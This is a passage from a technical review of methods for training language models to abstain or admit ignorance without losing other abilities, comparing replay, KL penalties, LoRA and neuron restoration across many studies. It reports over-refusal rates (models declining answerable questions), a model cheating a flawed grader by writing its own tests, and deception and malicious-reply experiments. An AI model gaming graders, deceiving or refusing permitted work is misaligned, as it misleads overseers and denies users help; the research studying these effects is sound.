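Eight scores rose and eight fell, and the average change was close to zero. MMLU scores without reasoning fell for all four models, by between 0.3 and 1.6 points, which might be a small real loss. But these scores are averages over 57 subjects, some with only 11 questions, and the standard error is roughly 1.5 points.

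The study's control run makes it look even less likely that the synthetic data caused a loss. When Wei and colleagues continued training on the old instruction data alone for 1,000 steps, the changes on the same two tests without reasoning ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss was on MMLU for the 62B model with longer pre-training, which lost only 1.6 points when the synthetic data was mixed in. Either the test is noisy or extra training on a model's original data also affects its scores.

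Wei and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic data from none to 100%, in effect a sweep of λ. A mix with 16% synthetic data was enough for the larger models to reject false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user endorsed them, and more made little difference until no ordinary data remained. Agreement with the user on matters of opinion kept falling as the synthetic share rose, with the biggest drops between 66% and 83% and between 83% and 100%, so including ordinary data weakened the intended effect. They did not publish MMLU scores for the mixes, so the 83% mix can't be compared with training on synthetic data alone to see how much general capability its one-sixth share of ordinary data preserved.

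### Honesty training with chat data

Later work on honesty training shows more clearly how ordinary data affects honesty than how it affects other abilities. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (listed under November 2025 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*) compares techniques on models that state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general honesty examples raised honesty from 27% to 65%.

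*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) adapted those data sets to Chinese models that their developers had trained to avoid topics such as the Tiananmen protests. Some examples show an honest reply to an instruction to deceive, and others show a confession after a deceptive reply. Only the honest replies counted toward the training loss. Over ten attempts at each question, one Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before this training and 73% after it, although none of the examples mentioned a censored topic.

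Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard instruction set with no honesty theme, also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data. Training on the same Alpaca questions with replies from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, made them less truthful. One explanation Casademunt and colleagues offer is that fine-tuning itself weakens the censorship training. If so, ordinary data in which every question gets an answer might weaken newly learned abstention in the same way. Casademunt and colleagues also found that data sets regenerated by the censored models generally worked better than the versions written by Western models.

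Their measurements covered truthfulness on censored topics, so they don't show whether mathematics or coding suffered. A 2026 experiment on GPT-4.1 did measure a loss, though only of factual accuracy. It used self-report fine-tuning, which *Spilling the Beans* (2025) introduced with 770 examples. In the training examples, the model answers a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. The training loss includes the wrong answers as well as the confessions. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, compared two versions of the training data built from the same 488 questions. One used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gave in ten tries, and the other used the model's own mistakes.

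| Model | Wrong on new questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | Gap in confessions under pressure to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 9% | about 5 points |
| Tuned on its own mistakes | 11% | 5 points |
| Tuned on answers it never gave | 48% | 48 points |

The last column shows results when a system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes. It is the share of wrong answers the model admitted were wrong, minus the share of correct answers it falsely said were wrong. The original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* produced a 43% error rate on the same factual questions.

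Training on targets that the model might have written itself did almost no damage, as the loss identity suggests, but the honesty it taught was less robust. When prompted to defend its answer, the untuned model stopped confessing, while both tuned models still confessed. When the prompt also told the model to conceal its mistake, the version tuned on its own mistakes did no better than the untuned one. Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations, including that a model can't learn to confess an error it believes, and the evidence supported neither. They used one model and mostly one random seed. If the pattern holds, trainers should use the model's own replies for the ordinary part of the loss, which is meant to change nothing, but should not assume that such replies will also work for the part that has to teach something new.

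### Abstention training with mathematics in the mix

No published study of abstention training seems to vary λ alone and then test abilities outside the task. The available evidence comes from training recipes that combine ordinary data with many other design choices.

Reinforcement learning has no target replies to mix, so replay means including ordinary problems that earn the usual reward for a correct answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, combined trivia questions, mathematics problems and requests for long answers. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable. They removed the KL penalty that this kind of training often uses to keep models near their starting point, and relied on the data instead. They trained two versions of each model. For long answers, the training checked only the final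 text in one version and also checked a summary of the model's reasoning in the other.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics declined | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, starting model | 40.6% | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Final answer checked | 82.0% | 66.6% | 49.2% |
| Reasoning summary checked | 84.4% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 5.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Final answer checked | 78.1% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
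| Reasoning summary checked | 74.2% | 62.5% | 47.5% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. MiMo improved by the equivalent of three to five problems on each year's set while learning to decline. One version of Qwen3 lost about two problems per set and the other lost at most one, which is weak evidence of a loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on their mathematics data made Qwen3 forget, because that data was of lower quality than the private data used to train Qwen3. This would match Ding and Wang's medical experiment, where poorly matched replay data reduced performance most on hard mathematics. The AIME scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so Qwen3 may also have begun declining problems it could solve.

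A comparison between supervised recipes suggests the same conclusion but is even less controlled. Recall Rewrite, which turned fewer than a tenth of its ordinary conversations into refusals, reduced mathematics performance far less than CRaFT, whose recipe calls for four refusals to every answer. The studies also differ in their starting models, refusal labels and baselines, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the ordinary data.

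Two studies of other kinds of fine-tuning vary the amount or proportion of data more directly. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) restores honesty to models that lost it during task training (a later section covers its main method). It varied the amount of data its baselines received to trace the trade-off between honesty and task performance. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) added examples of misaligned behaviour to ordinary training data. With only 1% of such examples, honesty fell by more than 20%, while MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and GPQA scores showed no systematic decline at any proportion. If refusals persist as that behaviour did when 99% of the data was ordinary, a trainer could raise λ a long way before a model stopped abstaining. However, in the reinforcement learning experiments of Shi and colleagues, a 1% share of unanswerable problems had little effect.

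## A KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point

Replay pulls a model back towards its old behaviour one sampled reply at a time. A KL penalty does a similar job by comparing probabilities directly. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, runs both models on the same text, and adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs to the loss. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes, the divergence is

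$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with outcomes weighted by how often *P* produces them. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The penalised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}$$

where the first term is the usual training loss and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The two directions

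The divergence changes when *P* and *Q* swap places, so a trainer has to choose a direction. Forward KL, KL(start‖tuned), averages over what the starting model would write. Reverse KL, KL(tuned‖start), averages over what the tuned model now writes. Suppose a factual question has three possible outcomes, and abstention training has made the model decline it far more often:

| Outcome | Starting model | Tuned model | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to reverse KL |
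|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.365 | −0.243 |
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.32 | −0.055 | 0.887 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.31 nats | 0.64 nats |

Reverse KL penalizes the new refusals about twice as heavily as forward KL. The refusal has become 16 times as likely, and reverse KL weights that ratio by 0.32, while forward KL weights it by only 0.02. The gap widens if the starting model almost never abstains. If its refusal probability were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, with the difference added to the right answer's probability, reverse KL would rise to 2.1 nats and forward KL only to 0.39.

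Forward KL gives a larger penalty than reverse KL when training removes an existing behavior. If the two models in the table swapped places, so that training removed abstentions, forward KL would be 0.64 and reverse KL 0.31.

For small changes, forward and reverse KL are both small and nearly equal. Raising the refusal probability from 0.02 to 0.03 gives a KL of about 0.002 nats in either direction. The 30-point rise in the table gives a forward KL roughly 160 times as large and a reverse KL roughly 290 times as large. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages a large change on one prompt but does little to prevent a slight drift on every prompt.

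### Which prompts the penalty covers

On an unanswerable prompt, the penalty opposes the very change that the trainer wants. Suppose the target is "I don't know", the starting model gives it a probability of 2%, and the trainer applies the penalty to the same prompt. With forward KL, the loss is lowest when the refusal probability is (1 + 0.02β)/(1 + β). Reverse KL has no such simple formula, but a short numerical calculation gives its optimum:

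| β | Best refusal probability, forward KL | Best refusal probability, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 51% | 32% |
| 5 | 18% | 11% |

At β = 1, a model that fully minimized this objective would still answer the unanswerable question about half the time under forward KL and two-thirds of the time under reverse KL.

Abstention training is not meant to change how the model sorts a list or solves an equation, so a KL penalty on such requests opposes only side effects. The penalty needs no reference answers, because the frozen starting model supplies the probabilities to match. It can also cover questions that the starting model answers reliably, which should limit over-refusal. Questions that the starting model cannot answer reliably must be excluded, as with replay.

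An experiment in reinforcement learning for programming, with no abstention involved, shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on problems with a flawed grader, which the model could fool by writing its own test function. They compared the standard penalty, which covers the prompts used for training, with one that covers the model's replies when it has no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message). Both used reverse KL with a weight of 0.05. These are averages over the four system-prompt settings in the test:

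| Training | Problems solved | Replies that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Penalty on the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| Penalty on replies without a system prompt | 44.2% | about 0% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only the one applied away from the training prompt kept the gain in accuracy. The four-point gap is modest for a test of 150 problems, though it had the same sign in all four settings. The test problems were also the kind the model trained on, so the result gives little evidence about abilities outside programming.

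### Compared with replay

The KL divergence between two models' whole replies breaks down into a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_0}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here *P*₀ is the starting model, *P*θ the model in training, *x* the prompt and *y*<*t* the reply up to token *t*. The penalty has the same average gradient as replaying the starting model's own replies, but it is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of one sampled token at each position. For example, if the starting model would continue with "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40%, one replayed reply contains only one of the two words, while the penalty uses both probabilities.

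A KL penalty is also safer than replay on text from other sources. Replaying a program written by a person trains the model to write like that person, while a KL penalty on the same program trains it only to predict each token as it did before.

A KL penalty requires the trainer to run a frozen copy of the starting model alongside the one being trained, or to store the starting model's probabilities at every position for a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. Reverse KL also requires sampling new replies from the model being trained, which reinforcement learning already does but supervised fine-tuning does not.

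Zhao and colleagues compared forward KL with replay in supervised fine-tuning, again for another purpose. They taught models to mention goblins, or to cheat on programming tests, always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They measured how often the models did this under other prompts. They applied both the KL penalty and replay to replies without a system prompt.

| Model and habit | No constraint | Forward KL | Replay |
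|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 39.4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.5% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 50.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | 87.1% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

The two methods were nearly equivalent, as expected from the mathematics, so the choice between them depends mostly on which needs fewer computing resources. Under the training prompt itself, the habits stayed about as common as before or became more common. The same effect could be a problem in abstention training. If every training prompt includes an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, as in the mathematics experiments of Shi and colleagues, a penalty on prompts without that instruction may lead the model to abstain only when the instruction is present.

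### A penalty in confidence training

The best-known test of such a penalty in honesty training comes from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They trained models to estimate the probability that a given answer was correct, rather than to abstain, using about 20,000 answers marked right or wrong. The models were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each with and without instruction tuning.

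The paper measures the estimates in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 50% is guessing. Averages over the six models were as follows:

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
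|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

The penalty made the models' confidence much better calibrated but hardly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the confidence afterwards can also improve calibration without changing that ability, so the penalty mainly improved what is easier to fix.

Kapoor and colleagues call the penalty "KL", but their appendix describes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. It averages the two models' distributions, measures the KL divergence of each model from that average, and averages the two results. For the example above it gives 0.095 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The researchers found either direction of KL alone "insufficient for optimal performance", though they published no scores for that comparison. They applied the penalty only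 to the tokens of the target sequence, not to unrelated prompts.

The experiment cannot show whether the penalty protected general capabilities, because neither measure counts correct answers and the tuned copy generated none of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues used the untuned model to answer and a separately tuned copy to judge the answers. In their programming test, Mistral 7B's score on 62 easy problems is 27.4% both with and without tuning, because the untuned model wrote the programs in both cases.

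That separation is itself a way to avoid collateral degradation. Kapoor and colleagues compared LoRA with a small classifier that reads the frozen model's internal state. The classifier beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good confidence estimates on open-ended questions required LoRA, and the best version also phrased the judgement as a question in words. After training on multiple-choice questions, this version transferred well to open-ended ones and beat even a classifier trained on them, while a classifier trained on multiple-choice questions transferred poorly. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

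An application could therefore withhold any answer that the tuned copy rates as doubtful, without changing the answering model's mathematics or coding abilities. The ratings could also come from a different model, since Mistral 7B rated LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B rated its own. However, the application would have to switch between two sets of weights, and withholding correct answers would still count as over-refusal. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that does both jobs, but expect it to be hard to train one without harming its other abilities.

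### Keeping "I don't know" while learning new facts

Here the starting model already abstains well, and the danger is that other training will remove this behavior. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented contracts, invented authors, or news from 2025, none of which could have been in the models' original training data. They then asked 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models learned the new facts almost perfectly but stopped abstaining altogether.

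SEAT applies forward KL to altered copies of the training questions. For example, if the model is learning the delivery address in a contract between two invented companies, the trainer replaces the companies' names with random ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The starting model would respond that it has no information about such a contract, and the penalty, with a weight of 1, holds the tuned model to that response. The penalty therefore encourages the wanted behaviour, and forward KL penalizes lost abstentions more heavily than reverse KL does. SEAT also freezes a random 80% of the weights.

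Shen and colleagues tested each part separately, using Llama and the invented contracts. Human judges counted a reply only if it admitted ignorance and referred to the question's content.

| Training | Replies that properly admitted ignorance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% |
| KL penalty, all weights trainable | 63.0% |
| 80% of weights frozen, no penalty | 80.6% |
| Replay of other questions the model could not answer | 80.6% |
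| Both parts (SEAT) | 95.4% |

The penalty helped a great deal, but on its own it did worse than either freezing or replay, and the gap on 187 questions was much larger than chance would plausibly produce. The penalty's prompts all resembled invented contracts, while the test asked about imaginary creatures and sports, which may explain part of the gap. The runs with frozen weights also used twice the learning rate, which complicates the comparison, although a higher rate would normally cause more drift. Every run used the same penalty weight, so the experiment did not test whether a stronger penalty would have closed the gap.

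SEAT scored 95% to 100% across both models and all three sets of facts, compared with 49% to 81% for replay. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on invented contracts and asked about invented authors, or the reverse, it still abstained at least 91% of the time. The models also correctly answered 99% of well-known factual questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, though questions this easy are a weak test of over-refusal.

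Shen and colleagues also ran ten general benchmarks on the Llama model that had learned the contracts. GSM8K fell from 76.3% to 74.3%, which is within the noise, MMLU went from 63.8% to 64.0%, and TriviaQA rose from 51.0% to 57.6%. None of the ten covers coding or instruction following. Shen and colleagues ran these benchmarks only on the complete method, so the results don't show how much the KL penalty contributed or how much ordinary fine-tuning would have lowered the scores.

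### The price of a strong penalty

A 2026 sweep from another kind of fine-tuning shows the trade-off most clearly, provided its columns are read correctly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, had a model with a malicious system prompt write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those sequences, and it began to give malicious replies to ordinary questions. A KL penalty reduced this side effect:

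| KL weight | Malicious replies | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

The last column measures how well the model learned the new task, not its general ability. In abstention training, the equivalent measure would be the share of unanswerable questions the model declines, and the equivalent of malicious replies would be over-refusal or worse mathematics. A strong penalty reduced malicious replies eightfold but also lowered performance on the new task by 12 points. A narrower penalty, which limited movement only along a measured "malicious" direction, reduced malicious replies to about 6% with no loss on the number task.

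A weak penalty can be enough when it covers the right prompts. Zhao and colleagues also varied the weight of their penalty on replies without a system prompt from 0.01 to 1. Even at 0.01, the cheating rate was at most 0.7%, except under a prompt that openly invited cheating, where it was 7.6%. Larger weights mainly reduced the number of problems solved.

Tests of general ability are less encouraging. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on step-by-step solutions in subjects such as science and medicine. They measured general ability by the average score on five benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Without a constraint, models of several sizes lost 30 to 40 points after training on science. Weak reverse KL penalties didn't reduce the forgetting, while strong ones stopped the model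 from learning the new subject and still didn't preserve its old abilities.

*PG-SFT* (2026), a study of training models to act as agents, reports a similar failure. Its KL penalty cut drift from the starting model by two-fifths, from 0.073 to 0.043, and the model fitted new examples of the task about as well as it did without the penalty. But the penalty did not preserve general abilities any better. The drift figure covers only the replies in the training data, so it may have missed changes on other prompts. If the penalty in both studies covered only the training examples, it would have resisted the new learning while doing little to preserve coding or algebra skills. Neither result rules out that a penalty on a broad set of ordinary prompts could work.

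*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) narrows the penalty in a different way. It splits forward KL into three parts: the change in the total probability of a correct reply, the change in how probability is divided among correct replies, and the change in how it is divided among incorrect replies. The paper proves that if the starting model is imperfect, a full penalty keeps even the best achievable model below perfect accuracy. The shortfall can be large or negligible, depending on the penalty weight β. For example, suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 otherwise, and its starting model abstains 2% of the time. With reverse KL, the best policy abstains 53% of the time at β = 0.25 and 99.8% at β = 0.1.

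The paper's method, CoKL, therefore penalises only changes in how the model divides probability among correct replies, and it applies this penalty to prompts from earlier tasks. This helps preserve several ways of solving a problem but does little to prevent over-refusal. In the three-outcome example, the fall in correct answers from 90% to 60% contributes 0.23 nats to forward KL, and the shift among the other two outcomes contributes 0.08. CoKL's term is zero because the example has only one correct reply. The practical version also pushes the model towards stored correct replies when none of its sampled replies to a prompt is correct, but a model that has begun to decline a third of the questions it knows would rarely trigger this.

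## Training only part of the model, or none of it

SEAT, described in the previous section, froze a random 80% of the weights. LoRA keeps all the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. Several recent abstention methods change no weights.

### What LoRA trains

A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*₀. LoRA replaces that matrix with

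$$W = W_0 + BA$$

and trains only *A* and *B*, two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*₀. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, applied LoRA to a model whose layers pass along 1,024 numbers. A square matrix of that width has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. At their rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and 1,024 columns, and *B* has 1,024 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 32,768 weights, about 3% as many. Over the whole model, LoRA trained 8.1 million weights and full fine-tuning trained 396 million. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the starting model until training begins.

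The correction adds *B*(*Ax*) to the layer's output. *A* reduces the 1,024 input numbers to 16, and *B* turns those 16 back into 1,024. The correction is therefore unaffected by any part of the input that *A* maps to zero, and it can change the output in only 16 independent directions. If trivia questions and algebra problems produce different patterns in *x*, a correction that responds only to the trivia patterns does not change the layer's output on algebra problems.

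However, nothing in the training selects *A*'s patterns that way. The loss on a set of trivia questions is the same whether or not the correction also responds to algebra. Abstaining may also need only a very low rank. If refusals largely share one internal direction, as the results of Son and colleagues suggest, a rank-1 correction could in principle push every prompt towards a refusal, as long as *A*'s single row responded to something all prompts share. A low rank doesn't keep the correction small, either, since training can make the entries of *A* and *B* larger. Alderete and colleagues also multiplied the product by 16, a standard kind of scaling.

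The evidence on LoRA is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older model for classifying text, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 points with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so it had also learned less. LoRA has not prevented over-refusal in abstention training, which still occurred in the GRAIT paper's comparison even though every method there used LoRA.

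### Aiming the correction away from old knowledge

A trainer can choose the directions instead of leaving them to chance. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, set up the two thin matrices in four steps:

1. Run the starting model on 256 examples of the new task and 256 examples of the knowledge to keep, and record each layer's outputs.
2. For each layer, summarise both sets of outputs as matrices, *C*new and *C*old, which show how strongly the outputs point in each direction.
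3. Compute (1 − β)*C*new − β*C*old, and find the directions in which the result is largest (its top eigenvectors).
4. Set *B* to those directions and *A* so that *BA* reproduces the layer's original output along them. Subtract the same *BA* from the frozen weights, so that the model as a whole starts unchanged.

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old knowledge counts. Suppose the new task has strengths of 10 and 6 in two directions, and the old knowledge has strengths of 9 and 1 in the same directions. With β = 0, the method picks the first direction. With β = 0.5, the scores become 0.5 and 2.5, so it picks the second, which the old knowledge barely uses.

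The paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples, which is ordinary task training with no abstention. The first three tests below measure general knowledge, and GSM8K measures the new skill:

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.5 | 18.9 | 5.9 | not given |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.4 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
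| LoRA | 46.8 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0 | 44.3 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 53.5 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.8 | 50.5 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 52.5 |

Plain LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning and learned less mathematics. SC-LoRA at β = 0.8 learned more mathematics than either and lost only two points on TriviaQA, while the others lost five or six. Its advantage on Natural Questions is less convincing, because the 256 examples of knowledge to keep came from that data set. The scoring also requires an exact match, so some of the drop there may come from models that had learned to give the right answer as part of a worked solution. Every figure comes from a single training run.

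SC-LoRA sets only the starting point of training, so the matrices can turn towards other directions later. Even the best version lost nearly half its score on Natural Questions. For abstention training, the examples of abilities to preserve could be mathematics, code and ordinary instructions. The method would probably help less against over-refusal, because the GRAIT results suggest that few directions teach a model to refuse unknown questions without also teaching it to refuse known ones.

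### Is it the rank or the learning rate?

LoRA can cause almost no side effects or severe ones at the same rank. In another SC-LoRA experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics data in which 1% of the examples were harmful replies, then asked the model 330 malicious questions:

| Training | Learning rate | Most harmful grade of reply | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00002 | 1.2% | 31.7 |
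| LoRA | 0.00005 | 23.6% | 37.7 |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 41.5% | 41.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 23.9% | 41.5 |

At about equal skill in mathematics, LoRA damaged the model's safety training more than full fine-tuning did. Comparing the two methods only at the lowest rate would suggest that LoRA protects safety training.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA also respond differently to the same learning rate. When *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) taught a model to reply in German, LoRA behaved like full fine-tuning when its learning rate was about eight times as high. Using the same rate for both therefore trains the full model much harder, and that alone may explain a difference in forgetting.

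*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on mathematics at several learning rates and saving intermediate checkpoints. When each method used the rate that gave its best mathematics score, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as earlier work had reported. Across all the rates, however, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off, forgetting less for the same or greater skill in mathematics. In a parallel experiment on a small GPT-2 model, higher LoRA ranks also gave better trade-offs, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank protected old abilities. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) finds that the learning rate affects forgetting without LoRA too. Among models fine-tuned to the same training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability.

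Alderete and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained a 400-million-weight encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 random seeds for each method. At conventional learning rates (0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning), full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. They then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data, and each did best at a quarter of its conventional rate. Retrained at those rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.75 to 0 points, well inside the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. LoRA was more sensitive to a badly chosen rate. At five times the conventional rate, it scored 68.0%, while full fine-tuning scored 83.2%.

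This result measures how well the models learned the task, not their ability in mathematics or coding, which an encoder can't do. The study's nearest equivalent to over-refusal is the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that a model labelled unsafe. At the conventional rates, this share was 8 to 20 points higher with LoRA in three of four pairings, and 5 points lower in the fourth, where the models also learned to write a reason for each label.

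Some findings still favour LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train small corrections, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. This doesn't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. In one of the other three settings, the search had picked an unusually high learning rate for LoRA, and LoRA forgot the most. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) added a penalty meant to spread LoRA's update over more of its available rank, which improved both learning and retention. Capping the size of the update produced much of the same improvement.

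LoRA still takes fewer resources to train and is easy to remove. But trainers can't rely on its rank limit to reduce side effects, and should compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at settings where both decline the same share of unanswerable questions.

### Does task training destroy the knowledge of what to decline?

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* starts from the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning makes a model less honest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became much less willing to admit ignorance after it was fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require combining several facts. The paper argues that the model could still tell what it didn't know and had only stopped saying so.

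They offer two pieces of evidence. First, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal state whether a question in FalseQA had an answer. FalseQA pairs false-premise questions with answerable counterparts. The probes worked well at every layer of the fine-tuned model, and probes trained on the model before task training also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment. Second, when they trained the fine-tuned model on "I don't know" examples, its honesty scores recovered substantially within 60 updates.

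The probes are the stronger evidence, though a probe can succeed by detecting the odd wording of a false premise, whether or not the model represents the premise as false. Fast recovery could mean that an old ability has come back, or that the model has learned to say a stock phrase more often. More refusals on both kinds of question would look like recovery on some measures. The published scores below show that something like this happened.

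### Restoring selected neurons

Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration repairs the model by returning a selected 20% of the weights to the values they had before task training. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix. The method has two stages and uses 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples.

The first stage picks the neurons. For each one, the method measures the average squared gradient of the loss on the honesty examples, *s*hon, and on the task examples, *s*task. A large value means that small changes to the neuron matter a lot for that kind of example. The priority score is

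$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \cdot \log\frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

With natural logarithms, a neuron with *s*hon = 4 and *s*task = 1 scores 5.5. A neuron that matters equally for honesty and the task scores 0, and one that matters more for the task scores below 0. The method selects the top-scoring half of the neurons in each layer. It then ranks the layers by how far task training moved those neurons, relative to their original size, and restores the selected neurons in the top 40% of layers, so it restores 20% of all neurons.

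Restoring the neurons alone does not bring back the old behaviour, because task training has changed other neurons they used to work with. The second stage therefore adds a correction to the restored weights that brings the layer's output on the honesty examples as close as possible to the original layer's output. The method calculates this correction directly, without training, using a formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 technique for deleting weights from a network and adjusting the rest to compensate. The whole repair took about four minutes on one processor, compared with nearly nine for refusal tuning on 5,000 examples.

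The paper compares the repair with four ways of training on "I don't know" data. Refusal tuning applies the supervised recipe from the first section after the task training. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. ORPO combines that comparison with the supervised loss in one stage. Rehearsal mixes a small amount of refusal data into the task training. Unlike replay used to protect general capabilities, it is meant to preserve the refusals.

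The paper measures honesty in two ways. One is the gap between the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, *u*, and the share of answerable ones, *a*. The other is F1, a combination of precision and recall. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of question,

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{1+u+a}$$

A model that declines everything therefore scores 66.7%. Three of the paper's five honesty tests come from UnknownBench, which is balanced in this way, so the two published measures determine *u* and *a*. These are averages over the three tests:

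| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before honesty training | 30.65% | 31% | 13% |
| Refusal tuning | 27.05% | 89% | 68% |
| Rehearsal | 29.15% | 98% | 94% |
| DPO | 29.00% | 87% | 60% |
| ORPO | 29.60% | 77% | 46% |
| Neuron restoration | 30.30% | 83% | 53% |

Restoration reduced HotpotQA accuracy the least, by a third of a point, compared with 3.6 points for refusal tuning. Based on the scores, the test appears to have had about 2,000 questions. The standard error at that size is about one point, so only the loss from refusal tuning is clearly larger than noise.

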